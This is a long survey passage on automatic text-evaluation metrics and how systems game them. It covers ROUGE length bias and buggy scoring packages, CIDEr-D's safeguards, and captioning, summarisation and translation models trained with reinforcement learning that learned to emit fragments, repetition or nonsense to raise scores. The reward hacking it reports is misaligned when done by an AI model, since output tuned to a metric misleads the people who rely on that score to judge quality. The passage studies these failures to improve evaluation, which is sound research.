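Random summaries scored five points higher at 85 words than at 43, purely because they were longer. Normalising the scores changed some conclusions. Compressing the extracted sentences lowered plain F1 by almost five points, but the compressed version ranked third of the 16 after normalisation. Normalisation also reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.50 to 0.21.

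But dividing by a random score favours short summaries, which Sun and colleagues note can beat the random baseline by a large percentage more easily than long ones. In the two TextRank rows, lowering the word limit raises the same program's normalised score from 1.259 to 1.331. Sun and colleagues read this as a sign that the shorter summaries are more effective, which may be right. But a developer could also cut the word limit just to raise the normalised score, although no developer of the 16 systems had tried this.

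It is also unclear how much of the length effect a correction should remove. In a small study by the same team, readers rated the informativeness of summaries made of an article's opening sentences on a seven-point scale. The average rose from 4.13 with a 50-word limit to 5.22 with a 110-word limit. Longer summaries do contain more information, so part of the rise in F1 is legitimate. Ratings of verbosity showed no clear pattern. The team concluded that human scores also need a correction for length, which makes it harder to use them to check a metric.

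Other researchers have tried different corrections:

- Schumann and colleagues would compare systems only within the same length bracket. This is the simplest remedy and leaves little to exploit, but it suits their own system, which can produce any length exactly, better than those that can't.
- *Revisiting the Gold Standard* recommends reporting length as a separate aspect of quality. It found two systems with nearly the same ROUGE-1 F1, although one wrote summaries about 40% longer than the other's.
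- Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, found a length bias in summarisation metrics generally and proposed a Bayesian normalisation. It brought most of the metrics closer to human ratings of coherence.
- *RECOM* (2026), a study of answers to Reddit questions, compares each system's score with the score of the same answers after shuffling them among the questions. The real and shuffled sets contain exactly the same texts, so a difference in overall length cannot explain the gap between them.

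The shuffled baseline would only partly counter Sjöbergh's trick. It removes the credit for words that are common across documents, but a chain of words from the right document would still score higher than a chain from the wrong one.

### How settings and software errors change the score

ROUGE has many options, and changing them can raise a score even when the summary stays the same. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, reviewed 2,834 papers that computed ROUGE and found that only 5% listed their settings. By his criteria, only 20% gave enough detail in the paper or its code for someone else to repeat the evaluation.

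To see how much the settings matter, he scored one fixed baseline, Lead-3, on CNN/Daily Mail. Lead-3 returns the first three sentences of each article. The table shows changes from the default F1 score, in points.

| Change to the scoring | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stemming on | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Stop words removed | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Recall reported instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
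| F-score weighted towards recall (β = 1.2) | +1.33 | +0.61 | +1.21 |
| Sentence boundaries removed | 0 | 0 | −11.17 |
| *Average gap between the top five models* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

Stemming alone raises ROUGE-1 scores by about three times the average gap between leading models. Sentence boundaries affect ROUGE-L because the program looks for a common subsequence sentence by sentence. Without boundaries, it treats the whole summary as one sentence, so two summaries that cover the same points in a different order lose most of their matches.

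The recall-weighted score in the table comes from a real mistake in a package that almost all captioning papers use. The package sets β to 1.2, whereas the balanced score uses β = 1. Grusky concludes from the package's history that its developers confused two options of the original program. The error raised scores in hundreds of papers, presumably without anyone intending it.

He also compared 17 unofficial ROUGE packages with Lin's original program on about 13,000 summaries. Only one always gave the right score. Of the papers that named their package, 76% had used one with errors, and Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers are affected. He counted any departure from the original score as an error, so an affected paper's results may be only slightly off. Some packages got every summary wrong, while others went wrong only with stemming on or only for ROUGE-L.

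To show how large the errors could be, Grusky entered Lead-3 in the comparison a second time under the name Rogue-3, with the same three sentences for each article but a different scoring package.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3, original program | 40.34 | 17.55 | 36.58 |
| BRIO, the best published system he lists | 47.78 | 23.55 | 44.57 |
| Rogue-3 | 73.89 | 55.80 | 73.89 |

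The package has a bug that makes it treat every character as a word. Any two English texts share most of their letters, so their measured overlap is very high. Grusky used the default settings and no other tricks. Because the package calls Lin's program to do the counting, he could truthfully have written that he had used the official software. A reader would probably have noticed a jump of 26 points over the best system, but would take the 1.68 points gained from an unreported switch to stemming for ordinary progress.

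## How was the captioning metric CIDEr-D designed to resist gaming, and did it work?

CIDEr-D has three safeguards against gaming, and on ordinary short captions they work against the tricks they were designed to prevent. But captioning models trained to maximize the score learned to game it another way, by ending captions mid-phrase, after words such as "with a".

### How CIDEr scores a caption

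CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches what most people wrote about the same picture. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, who introduced the metric in *CIDEr*, call this consensus.

The program reduces each word to its stem and then weights every run of one to four words by its rarity, using a method called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

$$g_k(s) = h_k(s)\,\log\frac{|I|}{d_k}$$

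Here h_k(s) is the number of times run k occurs in sentence s, |I| is the number of images in the collection, and d_k is the number of images for which at least one reference contains the run. The full formula also divides h_k by the number of runs in the sentence, but that division cancels out in the next step.

The weights of all runs of length n form a vector, g(s). CIDEr compares the candidate c with each of the m references s_j by taking the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 if both sentences contain the same runs in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none. CIDEr then averages over the references:

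$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g(c)\cdot g(s_j)}{\lVert g(c)\rVert\,\lVert g(s_j)\rVert}$$

The final score is the plain average of CIDEr₁ to CIDEr₄.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 images. "A" occurs in the references for all of them, "the" for 800, "dog" and "cat" for 50 each, "catches" and "frisbee" for 20 each, and "zebra" for two. The table shows scores for three captions against the reference "A dog catches a frisbee", based on single words only.

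| Candidate | Word precision | CIDEr₁ |
|---|---|---|
| The dog catches the frisbee | 3/5 | 0.997 |
| A cat catches a frisbee | 4/5 | 0.77 |
| A zebra catches a frisbee | 4/5 | 0.58 |

Plain precision penalizes a caption more for using the wrong articles ("a" or "the") than for naming the wrong animal. The rarity weights reverse this by making rare words count more than common ones. When Vedantam and colleagues removed the weights, the metric agreed with human judgments much less often. The weights are probably also why returning "A man is playing" for every video scored so much worse on CIDEr-D than on the other overlap metrics.

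Doddington's NIST metric also favours rarer runs, weighting each run by how hard its last word is to predict from the words before it. NIST adds up the weights of the matching runs and divides by the number of runs in the candidate, so writing "cat" or "zebra" for "dog" would lower the score equally. In CIDEr, "zebra" lowers the score more because a rare wrong word makes the candidate's vector longer. This discourages wild guesses, but it also rewards a system for leaving out anything it is unsure of. For example, "catches a frisbee", which names no animal, scores 0.88.

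NIST and CIDEr also treat multiple references differently. NIST, like BLEU, accepts a match in any one of them. If four people wrote "dog" and one wrote "puppy", BLEU gives either word full credit. CIDEr compares the caption with each reference separately, so "dog" earns credit from four of them and "puppy" from one. This makes it harder to score well by combining phrases from different references, but it favours the most common description over an unusual one that is just as accurate.

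CIDEr averages its scores for different lengths of word runs, so a reference written backwards still gets about a quarter of a perfect score. It gets full marks for single words and almost nothing for longer runs. BLEU avoids this by using a geometric mean, which is low when the score for any run length is near zero.

To test the metric, Vedantam and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two candidate captions was more similar to a reference caption. With 48 references per image, CIDEr matched the workers' choice for 84% of pairs, more than BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR. But when one candidate was written by a person and the other by a machine, CIDEr was the weakest of the four, matching 92.1% of choices against METEOR's 96.4%. The workers judged similarity rather than quality, and the researchers noted that the most typical caption is often not the one people like best.

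### The three changes in CIDEr-D

In a section on "gameability", Vedantam and colleagues proposed a modified metric, CIDEr-D, with three changes:

- CIDEr-D does not stem words. Plain CIDEr treats "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" as the same word, so a caption can use the wrong form without penalty.
- It penalizes a difference in length. Plain CIDEr sometimes gave higher scores to long captions that repeated words the system was confident about.
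- It clips repeated runs, as BLEU does, but separately for each reference.

With these changes, the score for runs of length n is

$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n = \frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}}\cdot\frac{\min\big(g(c),\,g(s_j)\big)\cdot g(s_j)}{\lVert g(c)\rVert\,\lVert g(s_j)\rVert}$$

where l is a sentence's length in words and σ = 6. The exponential is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, penalty. It equals 1 if the lengths are the same and falls to 0.88 for a difference of 3 words, 0.61 for 6 and 0.14 for 12, in either direction. Because it applies to every caption separately, a long caption cannot make up for a short one elsewhere, as it can in BLEU. The factor of 10 only brings the scores closer to the range of other metrics. Papers often multiply by 100 as well, so a score of 106.3 means 1.063 on a scale that runs to 10.

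Clipping is necessary because a length penalty on its own encourages padding. Suppose a caption has 6 words and the reference has 12, so the length factor is 0.61. If the system writes the same 6 words twice, the weight of each individual word in the caption's vector doubles. The vector still points in the same direction, so the cosine does not change, but the length factor rises to 1.

With clipping, the second copy adds nothing to the numerator if each matching word occurs only once in the reference, but it still doubles the length of the candidate's vector in the denominator, which halves the similarity. The padded caption now keeps 0.50 of the original similarity, less than the short caption's 0.61, so repetition no longer helps.

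This protection has a limit. Writing a caption twice halves its similarity however long it is, while the length factor keeps falling as the shortfall grows. The two are equal when

$$e^{-d^2/72} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad d \approx 7.1$$

Repeating a caption can therefore raise its score if the caption is half the length of its reference and at least eight words shorter. This rarely matters for COCO, the standard captioning collection, where references average about 10 words.

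Vedantam and colleagues wrote that CIDEr-D was more robust to gaming than plain CIDEr, but the figure they gave was a rank correlation of 0.94 between the two metrics. This shows that the changes hardly affect the ranking of ordinary sentences. Testing resistance to gaming would require captions written to exploit plain CIDEr, and the two metrics should disagree on those.

The COCO organisers adopted CIDEr-D for their public evaluation server. They also kept the test references private to reduce the risk of overfitting (Chen, Fang and colleagues, *Microsoft COCO Captions*, 2015). This prevents a team from fitting its system to the test captions, but the team can still train on CIDEr-D with the public captions for other images.

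Even when models weren't trained to maximize it, CIDEr-D was a poor measure of whether machine captions were as good as human ones. Chen and colleagues reported that human captions scored 0.854 on the server against five references. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) trained a model to imitate human captions, without using any metric, and it scored 0.947. Human raters considered only 38% of its captions "not bad", compared with 87% for a sample of human captions.

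### What happened when models trained on the score

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) used reinforcement learning to train captioning models on CIDEr-D. For each training image, the model writes one caption by always taking the most probable next word, and another by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. CIDEr-D scores both. If the random caption scores higher, training makes its words more probable, and if it scores lower, less probable. The method is called self-critical because the score to beat comes from the model's own usual caption.

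The method raised the best CIDEr-D score on the COCO server from 104.9 to 114.7. Rennie and colleagues also trained one of their simpler models on each of four metrics in turn. The rows show what they trained on, and the columns the resulting scores.

| Trained on | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions only | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 | 90.9 |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 53.9 | 24.6 | 94.4 |
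| ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 55.4 | 24.5 | 97.7 |
| METEOR | 25.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 | 80.5 |
| CIDEr-D | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 | 106.3 |

On each metric, the model trained on that metric scored highest. Training on CIDEr-D also gave the second-highest score on the other three metrics, whereas training on METEOR lowered every score except METEOR. This is some evidence in CIDEr-D's favour, but all four metrics count overlapping words and could fail to penalise the same flaws. The researchers collected no human ratings.

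Rennie and colleagues found a weakness in CIDEr-D by reading the captions. They report in an appendix that meaningless endings such as "with a" and "and a" at first dominated the gains in score, despite the metric's length penalty and clipping.

Neither safeguard does much against such endings. Adding two words to a caption of the right length only lowers the length factor to 0.95, and if the caption is too short, the extra words raise the factor. Clipping has no effect until a caption contains more copies of "a" than the reference does. The rarity weights do not help either, because very common words barely lower the score when they are wrong, and a phrase such as "in front of" often matches one of the references.

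The remedy was to count the end-of-sentence token, which marks the end of a caption, as a word. A caption that stops after "with a" then ends in a sequence that almost never appears in complete captions, and it gets no credit for a proper ending. According to Rennie and colleagues, this solved the problem completely.

However, it changed only the score used in training. The benchmark still computes CIDEr-D without the token, so a team that leaves the token out of training can get a higher published score with worse captions. Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, trained the same model with and without the token, each from four random starting points. The table gives average scores on the COCO test images.

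| Training score | CIDEr-D | Captions that end in a fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the end token | 128.9 | None |
| Ignores the end token | 130.9 | 49.6% |
| Ignores the end token, fragments deleted before scoring | 127.3 | None |

The second model's advantage comes entirely from the fragments. Without them, it scores lower than the properly trained model. About 90% of the broken captions ended in "a", and a caption ending "in front of a" is clearly unfinished, even without human ratings. The share of captions that were broken grew during training until it levelled off at around half.

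Leaving out the token raised the test score of AoANet, a leading model from 2019, by 3.4 points, enough to match the leading model of 2020. Hu and colleagues then checked how 25 captioning systems published between 2018 and 2022 handled the token. Twelve counted it, eight ignored it, and the code for the other five was unavailable. The few sample captions in a typical paper may not reveal the problem, because about half of captions end normally.

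Hu and colleagues proposed that each paper print a short signature, modelled on SacreBLEU's, recording how its training treated the token. The signature makes scores easier to compare, but it relies on honest reporting and does not remove the incentive. Self-critical training with CIDEr as the reward is still current, and *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) presents it as the method to improve on.

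### SPICE and SPIDEr

*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) tries to avoid the weaknesses of word matching by comparing the facts in captions. The paper points out that "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" share five consecutive words but describe quite different pictures.

SPICE parses each caption into a list of objects, attributes and relations. The caption about the girl yields six facts: there is a girl, she is young, she is standing, there is a court, it is a tennis court, and the girl is on top of it. SPICE combines the facts from all the references, accepts synonyms as matches, and computes F1 over the facts.

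SPICE agreed with human judges much better than CIDEr did. Anderson and colleagues compared each metric's scores for the 15 entries in a 2015 COCO contest, plus a set of human captions, with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human caption. The correlation was 0.88 for SPICE and 0.43 for CIDEr.

Anderson and colleagues also include a section on gameability in their paper, where they warn that a system could list the right objects, attributes and relations while ignoring grammar. They considered adding a measure of fluency but left it out to keep the metric simple. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper on describing traffic scenes, still cautions that SPICE overlooks fluency.

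When Liu and colleagues trained a model on SPICE alone, it did almost exactly this. Its caption for a photo of a fire engine included "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street". SPICE counts each distinct fact once, so repeating a fact does not lower the score. The captions were so poor that the team left this model out of its human ratings, even though SPICE had twice CIDEr's correlation with human judgment.

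Liu and colleagues concluded that a good metric should give high scores to captions that people consider good, and only to those. SPICE met the first condition but not the second, so they added SPICE and CIDEr with equal weight and called the result SPIDEr. They included CIDEr, which matches word sequences, to keep the captions fluent, and SPICE to check their content.

They then compared three versions of one model on 492 test images, with three raters per caption. One version learned only to imitate human captions, one trained on a weighted mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, and one trained on SPIDEr. The mixture version scored higher than the SPIDEr version on every metric the COCO server reported, including CIDEr-D (1.013 against 1.000). But the raters judged more of the SPIDEr version's captions "not bad", by a statistically significant 4 percentage points.

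Raters also preferred both of these versions to the one that only imitated human captions, so some of the gain from training on metrics was real. How much CIDEr-D contributed is unclear, because the team did not have people rate a model trained on CIDEr-D alone. All three versions had higher CIDEr-D scores than people but remained far below the 87% for human captions.

### CIDEr-R and references of varying length

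dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021), in *CIDEr-R*, found that CIDEr-D's own safeguards could cause repetition when the references are long. They had collected Portuguese image descriptions from Instagram posts, written for people with impaired vision. Each image had only one reference. The references averaged 37.8 words with a standard deviation of 26.8, compared with 10.5 and 2.2 for COCO.

One model trained on CIDEr-D described a photo as "foto aérea aérea aérea", or "aerial aerial aerial photo", then repeated the word for "houses". dos Santos and colleagues blame the fixed length penalty. A caption 12 words shorter than its reference loses 86% of its score whether the reference has 15 words or 60, so the model learns to pad its captions. As calculated above, once a caption is far enough below the reference length, clipping no longer outweighs the benefit of adding words.

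Their metric, CIDEr-R, keeps clipping but replaces the Gaussian penalty with separate penalties for length and repetition:

$$\text{Pen}_L = e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s))^2}{l(s)^2}}, \qquad \text{Pen}_R = \Big(\prod_{w} f(w)\Big)^{1/l(c)}$$

CIDEr-R's length penalty depends on the difference between the candidate's and reference's lengths, as a share of the reference's length. Its repetition penalty uses the product of a factor f(w) over the distinct words in the candidate. If a word also occurs in the reference, f(w) is 1/(1 + d), where d is the difference between its counts in the two texts. Otherwise, f(w) is 1 divided by the word's count in the candidate. CIDEr-R multiplies the clipped similarity by Pen_R^0.8 · Pen_L^0.2. The team chose the exponents by random search.

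For a caption of 12 different words and a reference of 24, each cell in the table gives the share of the original single-word similarity that remains, again assuming that each matching word occurs once in the reference.

| Metric | Caption written once | Same caption written twice |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr-D | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| CIDEr-R | 0.95 | 0.38 |

CIDEr-R removes the incentive to repeat, but its length penalty lowers the score of even a one-word caption by less than a fifth. Only the similarity part of the score therefore discourages a model from leaving things out. Models trained on CIDEr-R wrote shorter captions. Dos Santos and colleagues present these as useful summaries, but a short caption may omit details that a blind reader wants.

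The evidence that CIDEr-R is better overall is mixed. It performed about as well as CIDEr-D on human similarity judgments, but did 1.2 percentage points better for pairs of machine captions and a single reference. On the full COCO collection, which has about five references per image, the model trained on CIDEr-D had the higher SPICE score, 21.1 against 20.3. On a subset with one reference per image, chosen to make lengths more varied, the model trained on CIDEr-R scored higher, 23.5 against 22.7. SPICE ignores repetition, so these scores may understate the benefit of CIDEr-R, but the team did not ask people to rate the trained models' captions.

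dos Santos and colleagues also wrote 15 test cases to expose the metrics' weaknesses, each with a correct and an incorrect caption. CIDEr-R preferred the correct caption in four cases and CIDEr-D in one. For the reference "A young girl is preparing to blow out her candle", both metrics gave 537.4 to a version with "dog" instead of "girl". The correct paraphrase "A young girl is getting ready to blow out her candle" scored only 389.5 on CIDEr-R and 384.9 on CIDEr-D.

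## What happens when a system is tuned or trained on an overlap metric?

Optimising a system for an overlap metric nearly always raises its score on that metric, but human raters have found the resulting text better in some cases, unchanged in others and much worse in others. Two factors explain most of this variation: how far the optimiser can move from ordinary language, and whether the references are better than what the system would otherwise have written.

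### Tuning a handful of weights

The older procedure leaves most of the system alone. A statistical translation system of the 2000s gave each possible translation e of a source sentence f a total score, and chose the translation with the highest total:

$$\hat{e}(f;\lambda) = \arg\max_{e} \sum_{m} \lambda_m\, h_m(e,f)$$

The h_m are perhaps a dozen component scores, such as a phrase-translation probability, a language-model score and a word count, and the λ_m are their weights. Minimum error rate training (MERT), which Franz Och introduced in 2003, searches for the weights that give the highest corpus-level BLEU score on a small tuning set.

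Most small changes to a weight leave every chosen translation the same, so BLEU does not change smoothly with the weight. MERT therefore lists the best candidates for each sentence and varies one weight at a time. Each candidate's score changes linearly with that weight, so the program can calculate exactly where the top-scoring candidate changes. It computes BLEU for each interval between these points and moves the weight into the interval with the highest BLEU. Then it translates the tuning set again with the new weights, adds any new candidates to the lists, and repeats.

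An optimiser that can adjust only a dozen weights has little room to exploit a metric, but it still has some. For example, one system learned to delete 7.7% of its words.

Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) also compared metrics in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* by tuning the same system on each and asking people to judge the results. TER, a metric that counts the edits needed to turn the candidate into the reference, correlated well with human judgments, but people tended to prefer systems tuned on BLEU or NIST. In *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation*, Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng (2011) reported that people significantly preferred a system tuned on their own metric, TESLA, to the same system tuned on BLEU. A better metric can therefore produce a better system, but a metric that correlates well with human ratings won't necessarily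 do so.

### A search for the highest BLEU score

In a 2014 experiment, Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann optimized translations for BLEU alone. They wanted good translations that their system could produce, to use as tuning targets, as *BLEU Is Not the Colour* explains. Starting from ordinary machine translations of 52 German documents, their program made random changes, such as swapping two phrases or translating a phrase differently, and kept a change only if it raised BLEU against the reference. After a million attempts per document, the average score rose from 19.4 to 47.8.

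The optimised translations were mostly nonsense. In one example, the reference recommends a discussion with your doctor. The original machine translation is clumsy but conveys most of the meaning, and it shares no four-word sequences with the reference. The optimised version shares six, but it begins "with but the important thing is to its a doctor to mention".

The leftover words tend to come before or after the matching text. The stray "with" comes before the first matching phrase, and the same sentence has a stray "to" after its full stop. Another optimised sentence copies its whole reference and then adds "cancers" after the full stop. The program had to translate every phrase of the source, so it presumably put the words it couldn't match where they would break up the fewest runs of matching words.

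Smith and colleagues judged the quality by reading the output, which was enough because the text was so bad. Their search needed the reference translations, so no working system could run it on new text. The experiment still shows that raising a text's BLEU score does not necessarily bring it closer to a good translation. The reference would score 100, but the texts the search found with a score of 47.8 were worse than those with a score of 19.4. The language model's scores also fell as BLEU rose, so a system that still used its language model would have resisted many of these changes.

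### Reinforcement learning

A neural system has millions of weights or more, and MERT cannot search them one at a time. Developers use reinforcement learning instead, as in the captioning experiments. For each sampled output, training changes the model's parameters θ by an amount proportional to

$$\big(r(y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here r(y) is the score, or reward, of output y for input x, p_θ is the probability the model gives that output, and b is a baseline, often the average reward. This method is called REINFORCE. Self-critical training is a version of REINFORCE that uses the score of the model's usual output as the baseline.

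Training normally begins with imitation, in which the model learns to predict each next word of human-written texts. Without this step, the model would start with random parameters and almost never write anything that earned a reward.

Google tried this in 2016 for the neural network that was to replace its older translation system. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, wanted a reward for single sentences, for which BLEU is poorly suited. They devised GLEU, which counts all runs of one to four words together and takes the lower of precision and recall:

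$$\text{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{m}{h},\, \frac{m}{r}\right) = \frac{m}{\max(h,\,r)}$$

where m is the number of matching runs, h the number of runs in the candidate and r the number in the reference. (A metric for grammar correction has the same name but a different formula.)

For the reference "The committee approved the budget late on Friday", the candidate that leaves out "late" has 17 matching runs out of 22. The reference has 26 runs, so GLEU is 17/26, or 0.65. The two-word candidate "The committee" has perfect precision but scores only 3/26. GLEU thus penalises short output without a separate brevity penalty, and it needs no smoothing. Like BLEU, however, it does not account for meaning. The candidate that changes "approved" to "rejected" also has 17 matching runs out of 26, so it gets the same score as the one that leaves out "late", even though it reverses the decision.

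Wu and colleagues first trained their models by imitation until the models stopped improving, then continued with a mixture of imitation and the GLEU reward. The table shows the English–French results for a combination of eight models, with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, imitation only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
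| Neural, after training on GLEU | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

Training on the reward raised BLEU by 0.8 points but did not change the human rating. The raters saw only 500 sentences, and Wu and colleagues note that a gain of this size may be too small for people to notice, so the result is not evidence that the training did harm. Still, they doubted its value enough to leave reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

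Tuning two decoder settings could also have produced about half of the BLEU gain. When the decoder just looked for the most probable translation, training on GLEU raised the score on the development set from 30.3 to 32.0. After the team tuned one setting for length and another for covering the whole source sentence, training on GLEU raised the score only from 31.4 to 32.2.

### When the score rises and readability falls

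Training on ROUGE did the clearest damage. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus and colleagues (2017) trained a news summariser in three ways: by imitation, with ROUGE-L as the only reward, and with a weighted mixture of the two. For 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
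| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores wrote the worst summaries. Their most common problem was a string of short, broken sentences at the end. One summary, about a racing driver, ends with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.6.

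One would expect ROUGE F1 to produce fragments like these, because a name or common word that is fairly likely to match raises the expected score even without a sentence around it. ROUGE-2 was no better as a reward. Paulus and colleagues found that it produced summaries that nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

The mixture solved the problem while keeping about half the gain in ROUGE-1, and people rated its summaries slightly above those of the imitation model. On a second collection, from the *New York Times*, it scored only 0.2 points lower on ROUGE-1 than the model trained on the reward alone. Imitation keeps the model close to normal sentences because it lowers the probability of word sequences that people don't write. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) similarly explains the failure by saying that a system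 trained only on ROUGE can lose what it learned about language from imitation.

Besides mixing in imitation, developers can limit what the reward changes by applying it to only one decision. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used reinforcement learning to pick sentences from the article, which a separate component then rewrote. People rated its summaries more relevant and more readable than those of an earlier system. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) reports the same result for a model trained on two rewards: a version of ROUGE that accounts for which words are important, and a score for whether one text follows logically from another (entailment). Both papers compared their model with another team's, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the reward contributed.

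A better-controlled success comes from grammar correction. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017), in *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model using the other GLEU as the reward. This metric also takes account of the n-grams in the uncorrected sentence. The model beat the imitation-trained version in both GLEU and human rankings. Grammar correction is probably a safer task for this kind of reward, since most of the output should repeat the input and fewer good answers are missing from the reference.

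A metric can also fail as a training signal for reasons unrelated to its agreement with human judgments. Casas, Fonollosa and Costa-jussà (*A Differentiable BLEU Loss. Analysis and First Results*, 2018) rewrote GLEU as a smooth function to train a translation model on it directly, instead of using it as a reward in REINFORCE. The model quickly learned to output the previous word of the reference at every step.

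This worked because such models normally see the earlier words of the reference during training, so the model could copy each word one position late. For the reference "the committee approved the budget", it could write "the" in place of "committee", then "committee" in place of "approved". Imitation training would count each of those words as wrong, because it compares the output with the reference position by position. GLEU counts a run of words as a match wherever it occurs in the reference, so the shifted sentence got a nearly perfect score. At test time, with no reference to copy from, the translations were very poor.

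### Does the reward matter?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether the reward caused the gains. They trained a German–English system with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, however bad, the score rose to 30.72.

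With a constant reward and no baseline, each training step raises the probability of whatever the model sampled. On average these changes cancel out, but the model mostly samples words that are already probable, so most steps make those words even more probable. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect because it concentrates probability on a few words. They suspect it accounts for at least part of the improvement in BLEU.

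They also simulated how hard it is for a good word to overtake the words a model initially ranks highest. The best word had a reward of 2, the ten words initially ranked highest had a reward of 1, and all others had a reward of 0. After 100,000 steps, the best word ranked first only if it had started second. In their real system, when the top-ranked word was wrong, the right word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

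If this is right, such training works only when the starting model is already nearly correct. Thorough gaming would also be difficult, because the model rarely samples the words that make up a strange, high-scoring sentence. This protection can still fail, as it did with the system that learned to praise a hotel in answer to everything.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the earlier experiment had left the model with little to learn. They also started with a German–English system but tried two kinds, one already trained on TED talks and one trained mainly on other text. They then trained both to translate talks, using BLEU as the reward.

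| Training on the talks | Start: talks | Start: other text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average as baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, five samples compared | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Imitation of the references | – | 29.38 |

The reward made little difference to the model already trained on the talks, but a large difference to the other one. The baseline helped because it let training push the model away from bad outputs as well as towards good ones. The constant reward helped neither model, which contradicts Choshen and colleagues. The two studies used different data and settings, so it is safest to conclude that a gain of half a BLEU point may have little to do with the reward, while a gain of several points probably depends on it.

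Both teams measured success in BLEU, so neither result shows whether people would have liked the translations better. Imitating the references also beat every reward in the table. If a developer has the references, a reward that compares outputs with them needs some advantage over imitation.

### BLEUBERI

The strongest evidence for training on an overlap metric comes from chatbots. Developers usually train these with a reward model, a neural network trained on many human choices between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether BLEU could replace the reward model.

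The researchers first took 889 pairs of chatbot answers in which a user had chosen the better one. They had strong language models write reference answers, then checked how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one the user had chosen.

| Method of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by a very small model | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
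| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |

Agreement was already above 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. A larger reward model did about as well as the smaller one (the paper gives both 75.6% and 77.6% for the larger model). BLEU did badly on mathematics, where one correct answer can take many forms.

This is surprisingly good for a formula that doesn't account for the difference in meaning between "approved" and "rejected". In one example, the better answer gave the world population in 2000 as 6.1 billion, in English and Ukrainian as requested, and its number and language headings matched the reference. The worse answer gave several wrong figures. Long answers contain many such details, and a bad answer will usually miss more of them. The test was also fairly easy because the researchers had removed every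 pair that the user called a tie.

For training, Chang and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a recent form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, here eight, and the training signal for each answer is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where r_i is the answer's reward, and r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so it makes no difference that BLEU scores are low for open-ended questions in general.

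The team drew 50,000 prompts from a public collection and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Each prompt had one reference answer, written by a person or a language model. The models trained for one pass over these prompts. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, with answers graded by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
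|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
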